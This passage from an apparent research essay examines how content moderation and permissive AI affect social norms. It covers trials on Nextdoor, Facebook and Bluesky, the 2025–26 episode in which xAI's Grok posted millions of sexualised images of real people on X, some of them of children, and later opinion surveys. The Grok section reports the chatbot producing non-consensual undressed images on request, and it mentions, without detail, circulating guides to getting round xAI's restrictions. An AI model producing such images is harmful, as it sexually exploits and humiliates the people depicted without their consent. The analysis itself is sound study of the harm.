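Another way to test the hypothesis is to leave rules and news alone and change only what people see. *Filtering Offensive Content Changes Its Visibility but Not User Behavior* (Grüning and Katsaros, 2026) reports two trials on Nextdoor, a neighbourhood social network where members use their real names and addresses. In each trial, half of the 100,000 members had offensive content filtered out, and the other half saw everything.

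| | First trial (2022) | Second trial (2023–24) |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden content | Comments that a member had reported and a program judged likely to be removed | Posts and comments that a program scored as toxic when they appeared |
| Members' countries | US | US, Canada, UK, Australia |
| Effect on views | 12% fewer views of offensive comments | 95% fewer views of offensive posts |
| Effect on what members posted | None detected | None detected |

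The first filter was weak because it considered a comment only after somebody had reported it, and by then many people had read it. The second scored content almost immediately and, according to the paper's figures, cut views of offensive comments by about 70%. Yet members in the second trial visited, read and posted as much as before, and wrote no fewer offensive posts or comments. The only other significant change was that the comments they read became slightly less toxic on average, which is an almost automatic result of filtering.

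This seems to contradict the German forum experiment, in which deleting hostile comments made participants less hostile, but the difference is probably largely because Nextdoor had so little to filter. In the forum, two of the six comments in each thread were hostile. On Nextdoor, the second trial's control group saw about 1,700 posts for every offensive one before the trial began, so removing 95% of the offensive posts hardly changes anyone's impression of the neighbourhood.

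Offensive writing was also rare, so the null result on writing is less conclusive than the sample size suggests. The researchers calculate that they could reliably detect effects as small as d = 0.02. Members in the second trial wrote an average of about 0.002 offensive comments each, with a standard deviation of about 0.05, so an effect of that size would be about 0.001 comments, or half the average. The filter might have reduced offensive comments by a fifth, and the trial would probably not have detected it.

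The filter was also hard to notice. Nextdoor did not tell members when it hid something they had written. Readers could turn the filter off with a small control labelled "Filter Comments", but they used it in fewer than 1% of the cases in which it appeared. Most members probably did not know that anything was missing, so they could not learn about Nextdoor's standards or their neighbours' views from the filter.

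The trials were also limited because they randomised individual members. Someone with a filtered feed lived among neighbours who might still see every insult, reply to it and set the tone of the next thread. Norms belong to groups, so changing what scattered individuals see is unlikely to shift them. Filtering some whole neighbourhoods and leaving others unfiltered would better test whether filtering changes norms.

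The trials also measured only behaviour on the site. Grüning and Katsaros acknowledge that filtering might have changed how members saw their neighbours. Someone who no longer came across the occasional insult might have thought better of them and still commented as before. The trials are therefore good evidence that quietly hiding rare offensive content doesn't noticeably change what people post, but they don't show whether it changes what people think others accept.

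### When a feed fills more of what people read

Exposure may matter more when it is a larger part of someone's reading. On the social network Bluesky, users can choose among feeds run by independent developers and communities. In *Algorithmic Cultivation*, Pal, Goyal and colleagues (2026) studied people who began to engage with a news feed, a science feed or a feed of Black users' posts. They compared them with people who hadn't engaged with that feed but had previously posted at a similar rate, on similar subjects and in a similar style.

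Afterwards, users of a feed wrote more like its posts than the comparison group did. The differences in style, such as the use of pronouns and other small words, were d = 0.27 for the news feed, 0.33 for the science feed and 0.43 for Blacksky, the Black community's feed. Users of all three feeds used about a third to a half less internet slang. Users of the news feed and Blacksky used words expressing anger about 36% more often.

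These effects are much larger than those found on Nextdoor, but the study design is weaker because users chose their feeds. The data don't record when someone first saw a feed, so Pal and colleagues counted exposure from the first time a user liked, shared, saved or replied to a post in it. Someone who has just become interested in science will start using a science feed and also write more like a scientist, and matching users on their earlier posts can't account for a new interest. People who comment on a feed's posts will also naturally use some of the same words.

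Even a real effect on language may not involve a norm. Users may drop slang because others in the feed might look down on it, or they may just absorb the style, as people do with ChatGPT's vocabulary. The study provides no evidence that users became more tolerant of slurs.

### Deletion with a warning

Facebook has used both silent hiding and open deletion, which makes it possible to compare them. A program scores how likely each comment is to threaten or incite violence. If the score passes one threshold, Facebook hides the comment, though readers can still find it by changing a setting. If the score passes a higher threshold, Facebook warns the author and deletes the comment, leaving no sign of it for other users.

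Horta Ribeiro, Cheng and West (2022), in *Automated Content Moderation Increases Adherence to Community Guidelines*, analysed 412 million comments that American adults wrote between June and August 2022. Randomly leaving up some violent threats would have been unethical, so they compared comments that scored just below the deletion threshold with those that scored just above it. These comments are almost the same, so differences in what happens next should come from the deletion.

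The line isn't perfectly sharp. Facebook deletes some comments below it, for example after a user reports them, and leaves up some above it. The researchers correct for this by dividing one jump at the threshold by another:

effect of deletion = change in later violations / change in the probability of deletion

In a hypothetical example, if crossing the threshold raises the probability of deletion from 20% to 70% and lowers later violations by 0.06 per user, a deletion reduces later violations by 0.06 / 0.5 = 0.12.

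The real estimate for people with no recent violations was also about 0.12 over the following week. Users just below the threshold averaged 0.23, so deletion roughly halved the number of violations. Deletion also made people comment less at first, by 4.6 comments from an average of 13. This effect faded within a month but the drop in violations lasted, so people had apparently come back and were keeping to the rules. Hiding a comment had no detectable effect on later violations or on how much people posted.

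Grüning and Katsaros think the warning explains the difference. Users can't learn from an intervention they know nothing about, and the silent filters Grüning and Katsaros tested had no effect either. They cite other studies in which visible interventions worked. On Twitter, a prompt to reconsider an offensive reply made people less likely to send it and less offensive later. On Nextdoor, a single screen of guidelines reduced the number of comments that members reported.

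Deleting and hiding comments on Facebook differ in more ways than this explanation implies. Comments near the threshold for deletion are worse than those near the threshold for hiding, so the two interventions apply to different comments and perhaps to different people. Deletion also removes a comment completely, and a warning carries the threat of a day's suspension for a second violation. A user who behaves well to avoid suspension has learned what Facebook punishes, but not necessarily what other users find acceptable.

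The warning explains the results for other users in the same thread even less well, since only the comment's author received it. In threads with 20 comments or fewer, a deletion led to 0.88 fewer violations by these other users. Longer threads showed no significant effect. Counting all users, violations in short threads fell by 0.95 from an average of about 1.5.

Some of that drop came from people commenting less, since the number of later comments also roughly halved. But the rate of violations fell too, from about 5.4 per hundred comments to 3.8. Perhaps fewer people were provoked because the provocative comment was gone, or its author came back in a milder mood and others responded in kind. People may also have taken their cue from the comments that remained, as participants in the German forum seem to have done.

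### Announced rules and quiet exposure

These studies give some evidence that an announced rule matters more than exposure. The marriage ruling changed perceived norms within days, and Facebook's warnings changed what authors wrote for at least a month, while two unannounced filters on Nextdoor changed neither posting nor reading habits. But only the Supreme Court studies measured what people thought others believed, and in the abortion case the public reaction seems to have had more effect than the decision.

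The short threads on Facebook suggest that exposure also matters when the content is conspicuous. One violent comment can influence the whole conversation when there are only ten comments, while one offensive post among 1,700 can have little effect on a neighbourhood. People also learn more from an announcement when they can see how others react to it. A terse change to the small print would lack both advantages, because few users would notice the rule and nobody would see a reaction.

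Some chatbot limits are visible to users, and others are easy to miss. A refusal that gives a reason resembles Facebook's warning without the threat of suspension, although it reaches only the person who asked. Partial compliance is closer to Nextdoor's filter, since users may not notice it. Companies also loosen limits both openly and quietly. OpenAI publicly announced adult mode, but when a model starts refusing less without an announcement, only the people who happen to ask will find out.

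The Nextdoor trials may be least informative about the case that worries people most, in which a permissive model adds offensive content. The trials removed such content from a place that had very little of it, and few members could have noticed a drop from one post in 1,700 to almost none. If a few residents began to post AI-written insults every day, the share could climb to one post in 50, and every neighbour would notice.

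## The Grok image episode and surveys of what people find acceptable

Over the winter of 2025–26, users of X did something similar to the residents in that example, but much faster and with pictures of real people. xAI's chatbot Grok has a public account on X, and anyone could reply to a stranger's photograph and ask Grok to alter it. Grok posted the result in the same thread, where everyone could see it, including the person in the photograph. People mostly use chatbots in private, so the episode is a rare chance to observe a permissive model being used in public.

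### What happened on X

In August 2025 xAI added a "Spicy" mode for adult content to Grok's own website. AI Forensics' *AI-generated Image Abuse* (2026) reports that people then increasingly asked Grok's account on X to undress people in photographs, with requests escalating through December. On 29 December X launched a feature for altering photographs, according to The Independent. Two days later Elon Musk, who owns X, shared Grok pictures of himself in a bikini and of a rocket with a woman's undressed body on it. The New York Times investigation *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026) dates the surge in interest to that day. Briefly's *Grok AI generated about 3m sexualised images this month, research says* puts the peak at 199,612 requests on 2 January.

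On 8 or 9 January, X limited image generation to paying subscribers. About a week later, it said that nobody could use Grok's account for pictures of real people in revealing clothing. *Undressed Images Spur Regulators* adds that X blocked such altered photographs worldwide, but blocked newly generated images only where they are illegal. Neither restriction covered Grok's separate app and website. Clubic's *Malgré ses promesses, Grok continue d’héberger des deepfakes sexuels non consentis* (2026) reports that in June WIRED still found dozens of sexual deepfakes of celebrities and an American politician on the website.

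Governments reacted within days. French authorities opened an investigation on 2 January, Ofcom on 12 January, and California's attorney general on 14 January. Malaysia and Indonesia blocked Grok on 12 January. The British government promised to outlaw both creating intimate images without consent and supplying tools for it (Hodge, 2026, *U.K. regulators move to curb AI nudification tools*).

Decisions have taken much longer. Canada's privacy commissioner concluded in June that the deepfakes broke the country's privacy law and that the company's changes didn't go far enough (Karadeglija, *Privacy commissioner says Grok deepfakes violated Canadian privacy law*, 2026). Ofcom decided in February that it had no jurisdiction over xAI in this case (Digital Policy Alert, 2026). In October it narrowed the investigation to X's duties on illegal content, and its *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited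 Company* (2026) still contains no findings on whether X broke the law. In November Oregon and Virginia sued SpaceX, which now owns xAI. *X Seems Legitimately Shaken by These Child Sex Allegations* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) describes theirs as the latest of several lawsuits.

Since early December 2026, a new European Union rule has banned AI systems made to create sexual images of people without their consent, and systems that companies sell without reasonable safeguards against such use (Law Society of Ireland, *EU bodies agree ban on 'nudification' apps*, 2026). The European Commission's investigation of X under an older law was still undecided when the ban took effect. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, doubts that the EU needed another rule. The older law already obliged X to assess the risks of its services, but X's three annual reports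 never assessed Grok.

### How many images, and how researchers counted them

Conger and colleagues counted Grok's images in a collection of posts held by an analytics company. They found 4.4 million between 31 December and 8 January, compared with 311,762 in the nine days before. They ran two AI models over 525,000 of the images, one to find women and the other to find sexual content, and checked a selection by hand.

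The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), which researches online hate and disinformation, randomly sampled 20,000 of 4.6 million images from a slightly longer period. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* reports that the CCDH's AI-assisted analysis found 12,995 sexualised images in the sample, which implies about three million on X.

*Grok Unleashed* (Bouchaud, 2026), produced for the European organisation AI Forensics, was the earliest of the large analyses. It also used 20,000 images, which an AI model sorted by what people were wearing. Bloomberg's *Musk’s Grok AI Generated Thousands of Undressed Images Per Hour* (2026) reported that the researcher Genevieve Oh followed Grok's account for 24 hours and counted about 6,700 images an hour that were sexually suggestive or showed people undressed by the AI.

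| Estimate | Period | What counted | Share of images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conger and colleagues | 1–7 January | Sexualised images of women | At least 41% |
| CCDH | 29 December – 8 January | Anyone in a sexual pose, in underwear or swimwear, or covered in fluid meant to look sexual | 65% |
| Bouchaud | 25 December – 1 January | Anyone in minimal clothing, such as underwear or a bikini | 53% |

The gap between 41% and 65% comes largely from the definitions. Conger and colleagues counted only women and chose a cautious figure, while CCDH included men, children and anyone in swimwear. The estimates of volume are fairly close. Oh's hourly rate comes to about 161,000 images a day, and 1.8 million images over nine days is 200,000 a day. One of the largest forums for faked sexual images of real people hosted 43,000 videos at its peak in 2023. At 200,000 a day, Grok made that many images in about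 five hours, although a video takes far more work than a still picture.

The estimate for children is rougher. CCDH identified 101 sexualised images of children in its sample, so the total is

101 / 20,000 × 4.6 million ≈ 23,000

With so few cases, the true figure could be anywhere from about 19,000 to 28,000 by chance alone, and the difficulty of judging age from a picture adds more uncertainty.

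None of these figures measures consent. Indicator, a publication on digital deception, noticed that adult content creators had joined the trend by asking Grok to undress their own pictures, and every row of the table includes those images. They were probably a minority. Bouchaud found that 97.5% of replies calling on Grok were to someone else's post, though that figure includes people who were only asking a question. Indicator also mentions a researcher who catalogued almost 500 cases by hand, which can show in detail what people asked for but not how common the requests were.

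### Copied wording and busy accounts

CIR's *Grok’d* looked at 1,625 requests that analysts collected during one hour on 7 January. More than half used similar or repeated wording, as we would expect if people were asking because others had asked. Of all the requests, 72% concerned images of women, and nearly all of those were sexual. Requests about men were more often meant to humiliate them.

Copying is the obvious explanation for the repetition, but people who want the same simple thing will also often ask for it in the same few words. The repetition may also come from how CIR's analysts found the posts, because they had to search by keyword, which brings up similar posts.

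Indicator has more direct evidence of coaching, with users of the messaging service Telegram exchanging tips and showing each other their results. Clubic reports that guides to getting around xAI's restrictions were still circulating openly in June. People who teach each other a technique and show off the results have at least the beginnings of a local norm, since each can see that the others do it and welcome it.

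One Telegram user complained that too many people were making requests under women's posts and that this would ruin things for everyone. He wanted the requests kept to private groups. His complaint shows that he expected the group to approve, but expected outsiders to object strongly enough to get the tool taken away. This single remark is the only evidence from the episode of what a participant thought other people would accept.

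CIR also says that prolific accounts produced a substantial proportion of the abuse, without giving the proportion. Bouchaud's sample suggests that many other people took part as well, because its 20,000 images came from about 8,500 users, or 2.4 images each. An average over a sample understates how many images each person really made, so it can be used to put a rough ceiling on the number of people involved. If the pattern held into January, the 4.4 million images came from at most

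4.4 million / 2.4 ≈ 1.8 million accounts

X has over 500 million users, so fewer than 0.4% of them would have asked Grok for any image at all. That is far below the 25% that overturned conventions in the experiments Baronchelli describes. But the images appeared under other people's photographs, where readers couldn't see how few people had requested them.

### A local norm or an easy tool

Easier access could explain a sharp rise in undressed images without any change in norms if many men had always been willing to make them and X had just reduced the effort to one short reply. If a norm was forming, people should also have become more likely to request these images after seeing others do it.

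The timing gives a little support to the second account, because the feature had existed for two days before Musk's posts and the surge came after them. But millions of people learned from those posts both that Grok could do this, which is information about access, and that the site's owner found it funny, which is an institutional signal.

The fall is also hard to interpret. AI Forensics found people in minimal clothing in about half of Grok's images around the new year and in fewer than 10% on 13 and 14 January. The paywall was introduced between those dates, and unverified users had made 78% of the images before it. X probably added safeguards in that period too. The drop shows that the images depended on what Grok would produce, but it doesn't show that anyone had stopped wanting them or had come to think them wrong. A count of the requests Grok was now refusing would be better evidence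 of that, but none has appeared.

Indicator cites a WIRED report that people had used Google's and OpenAI's chatbots to make similar images, but CIR saw far less visible abuse of ChatGPT and Google's image tool than of Grok. Those products answer in private, so other people don't see the requests and copy them. They also have stronger safeguards, so the comparison can't show whether there was less abuse because fewer people imitated others or because the images were harder to make.

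People who made such requests in public may not have expected others to tolerate them, because someone who can't be identified can break a norm that is still fully in force. In Pittsburgh, participants held back from an anti-immigrant donation when they thought disapproving neighbours would see it, but most of the people who asked Grok had little to fear from neighbours. Bouchaud found a face in only 30% of their profile pictures and a first name in only 27% of their usernames. (Where either was present, about 83% appeared to be men.) In Brazil, too, accounts whose names revealed nothing about their owners changed least after the election.

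Public replies to the images were mixed. One woman demanded that an image of her be deleted and said she had never given permission. CIR's analysts saw several users respond to altered wedding pictures and professional portraits by asking why the woman had put a photograph online. The question implies that alteration is a predictable hazard and that the woman is responsible for guarding against it. Someone who read enough of these replies might conclude that nobody blames the man who requested the alteration.

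The evidence is therefore strong for easy access and fairly good for imitation. A local norm is likely in the Telegram groups, but a norm among X users in general remains a guess. X could test for one by checking whether users who happened to see such requests were more likely to make one than similar users who hadn't. Outsiders would struggle to do the same, since X has blocked at least one attempt to study sexual images on the site, according to Marsh's *Sexualized images on X*.

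### What the public would allow

Surveys include people who watched the episode without taking part. In January 2026 YouGov asked British adults what AI companies should be allowed to generate. Of those surveyed, 87% said companies should not be allowed to produce "undressed" images of adults, and 5% thought it was acceptable. For such images of children, the figures were 96% and 1%. Between 92% and 97% supported bans on other kinds of content, including hate speech and sexually explicit content showing adults who hadn't consented. Opinion was more divided on realistic images of public figures, with 72% against and 12% in favour.

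The American version of the poll, YouGov's *Acceptability of AI Uses* (2026), surveyed 1,133 US citizens between 8 and 10 January, in the middle of the episode. It asked whether publicly available AI tools "should or should not be allowed" to do each of 15 things. The item on undressed images of real adults gave underwear, lingerie and bikinis as examples and specified no nudity. Eighty per cent said tools should not be allowed to make such images, 9% said they should, and 10% didn't know.

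The wording leaves out consent, so some of the 9% may have been thinking of people who want a picture of themselves in a bikini, as the adult creators on X did. The separate item on sexually explicit images does mention consent, and only 4% would allow those images.

Men were more willing than women to allow the undressed images (14% to 5%). Among people under 30, 6% would allow them, compared with 12% of those aged 30 to 44, though these figures are rough because each group had only about 300 people. Republicans and Democrats were almost equally opposed, at 80% and 83%.

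These are large majorities, but they concern a rule for companies. Someone can want a tool banned and still laugh when a friend uses it, or think it should be legal and despise anyone who uses it on a colleague. YouGov also asked only about personal attitudes, not about either kind of expectation.

### How judgments vary with the circumstances

Henry, Beard and Given (2026), in *‘It’s still abuse’*, surveyed 7,231 people in Australia, the UK and the US about the conduct of people who make sexual deepfakes without consent. Respondents judged vignettes, or short descriptions of cases, that varied in who the target was, how the maker knew them, and what the maker did with the deepfake.

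Respondents strongly condemned the practice. They found it less acceptable when the target was the maker's partner than when the target was a celebrity. They were less severe when the maker kept the image for personal use than when he meant to distribute it.

Grok's account on X published every image it made, and most of its targets were not celebrities. Public figures appeared in only 6% of the images in Bouchaud's sample. The public therefore saw a version of the practice that people judge comparatively harshly. People judge the same image less harshly when a chatbot makes it in a private window, so if tolerance does grow, it is more likely to start there.

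The conditions in the vignettes are about harm and betrayal, and none of the reported comparisons concerns what other people do or expect. The variation therefore doesn't show that people's commitment to this rule depends on others, which would make it open to influence from a permissive model. A person could think a deepfake of a partner is worse than one of a film star and hold to both judgments whatever anyone else did.

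Henry and colleagues also found that respondents were not very familiar with the technology, so their views are more open to influence than their strong condemnation suggests. People who have hardly thought about private deepfakes of celebrities may not have a settled view of them.

### Why one survey can't show a change

A single poll can't show whether the episode changed opinion. If 87% of Britons opposed undressed images in January 2026, the figure a month earlier could have been 80%, in which case the episode would have increased opposition, or 94%, in which case it would have reduced it. Comparing two different surveys doesn't solve the problem. Henry and colleagues asked about people's conduct and YouGov asked about companies' products, so a gap between their results could come entirely from the questions. The gap between Britain and the US in YouGov's own polls could also come entirely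 from the questions.

YouGov repeated its American question between 1 and 5 April, nearly three months after X's restrictions. Its *AI Usage* (2026) gives answers from 1,082 US citizens.

| Share saying AI tools should not be allowed to | January | April |
|---|---|---|
| Generate "undressed" images of real adults | 80% | 76% |
| Generate sexually explicit content of real adults without their consent | 89% | 88% |
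| Generate "undressed" images of children | 90% | 90% |
| Generate hate speech against protected groups | 84% | 85% |
| Provide instructions for making weapons | 81% | 76% |
| Generate realistic images of public figures | 63% | 59% |
| Give personalised legal advice | 49% | 45% |

Opposition to undressed images of adults fell by four points, which is the direction the hypothesis predicts. But a fall of this size could easily be chance. YouGov gives a margin of error of 3.9 points for each survey as a whole. For a figure near 80% the margin is narrower, at about 3.1 points in January. In April each person saw only ten of the 15 items, which widens the margin for this one to about 4.1. The margin for the difference is then

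√(3.1² + 4.1²) ≈ 5.1 points

so the true change could be anything from a fall of nine points to a rise of one.

The other rows make a specific effect of Grok look even less likely. Opposition to weapons instructions, pictures of public figures and legal advice also fell by four or five points, although the January episode on X did not involve legal advice. If the falls are real, people may have become slightly more relaxed about AI in general. Opinion did not change on the items closest to the scandal, sexual images of children and explicit images without consent.

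The January survey also came too late to serve as a true baseline, because the story had been in the news for a week. The 80% figure would already reflect any shock from the first days of January.

In YouGov's *End Violence Against Women Survey Results* (2026), 73% of British adults said in February 2026 that the government should do more about violence against women and girls, the same share as a year earlier, before the episode. British opinions of Musk and X hardly changed either. In January, 13% had a favourable view of Musk, similar to the previous September, and 12% had a favourable view of X, about the same as a year before. Despite the worldwide outcry, the episode seems to have left broad attitudes unchanged, though questions about a government's effort or an owner's popularity might miss a shift in what people accept from each other.

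### What teenagers see their peers do

Children's norms may be more at risk than adults', since schools were reporting such images years before Grok. The UK Safer Internet Centre and the company Nominet surveyed 2,000 children aged 8 to 17 and 2,000 parents. Particle.news' *UK Survey Finds Most Young People Fear AI‑Made Sexual Images* reports that 12% of those aged 13 to 17 had seen peers use AI to make sexual pictures or videos of other people. Sixty per cent of the young people worried that someone might use AI to make inappropriate images of them.

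The 12% is closer to an empirical expectation than anything in the adult polls, because it concerns the conduct of the teenagers' own peers. But it is weak evidence of how many teenagers make the images, because if one boy passes a picture round a year group of 200, all 200 could report it in a survey. For the same reason, pupils who have seen it happen may overestimate how many others do it.

The worry could work against a new norm, because teenagers who fear becoming targets have a reason to want the rule kept, and at 60% they are a majority. But they may not know this. If each of them believes that the rest find the pictures funny, pluralistic ignorance may keep them quiet when one arrives. A question about how many classmates they thought would object would have shown whether they hold that belief. None of the surveys described here included a question about what respondents thought other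 people accept, and no survey appears to have included one both before and after the episode.

### Whether the backlash strengthened the norm

Public condemnation can reinforce a rule by showing people that others still hold it. Visible protest seems to have shifted perceived norms after the *Dobbs* ruling. The reaction to Grok was also visible, with ministers and regulators on several continents denouncing the images within two weeks. In the US, the condemnation crossed party lines. Indicator reports that the Republican senator Ted Cruz called many of the posts unacceptable and a clear violation of a law he had co-sponsored.

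Even the company's tone changed. In early January Musk was joking about the pictures, and Indicator counted at least 30 celebratory posts about Grok that he published or shared over two days. By July xAI was suing one of its own users for allegedly making sexual images of children. In November, answering the lawsuits from Oregon and Virginia, the company called such material "abhorrent" and said the people who make it should be prosecuted. To blame users, xAI had to affirm the rule against this material. But its claim that they had worked to get around its safeguards is hard to reconcile with AI Forensics' finding that simple requests had been enough.

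A strengthening of this kind would hardly show up in the polls above, because opposition was already at 96% and couldn't rise much further. The backlash could only have changed expectations, by making people surer that others object and more willing to object themselves, but nobody measured either effect.

People also may not all have taken the same message from the backlash. Musk accused the British government of being "fascist" and of trying to curb free speech, according to Full Fact's *Censorship, public safety and the limits of free speech* (2026). People who accept that account can see the backlash as an attack by politicians they distrust, and not as evidence of what their own friends think. A third of Americans had a favourable view of Musk in January. Among 2024 voters, 15% of Donald Trump's and 9% of Kamala Harris's would allow undressed images of adults, although large majorities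 of both groups would not.

X's first restriction, a paywall, may have made it even less clear what was acceptable. CIR describes widespread outrage at the paywall for implying that people needed a subscription, not consent, to undress a stranger in an image.

New laws are better evidence that the norm was already strong than that it has grown stronger. Legislators moved fast because hardly anyone would defend the images. The European Parliament's *AI Act* quotes the Parliament's negotiator, Michael McNamara, as saying that undressing apps exist to humiliate, degrade and objectify people, overwhelmingly women. The laws may still change how people behave through fear of punishment, as Facebook's warnings did, without changing what people think others accept.

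The backlash may also have done what the Telegram user wanted. Posting requests under women's photographs is now harder and riskier, but private groups and less restricted tools remain. If the practice moves there, most people will see less of it and may reasonably conclude that the norm has held, while members of the groups will see only one another. *Doing gender* (Henry, Vowles and Beard, 2026), a study of how men carry out image-based abuse online, recommends encouraging bystanders to intervene and interrupt the flow of images. Bystanders can do that on a public thread or in a school's group chat, but there may be none in a group whose members all joined to trade such pictures.
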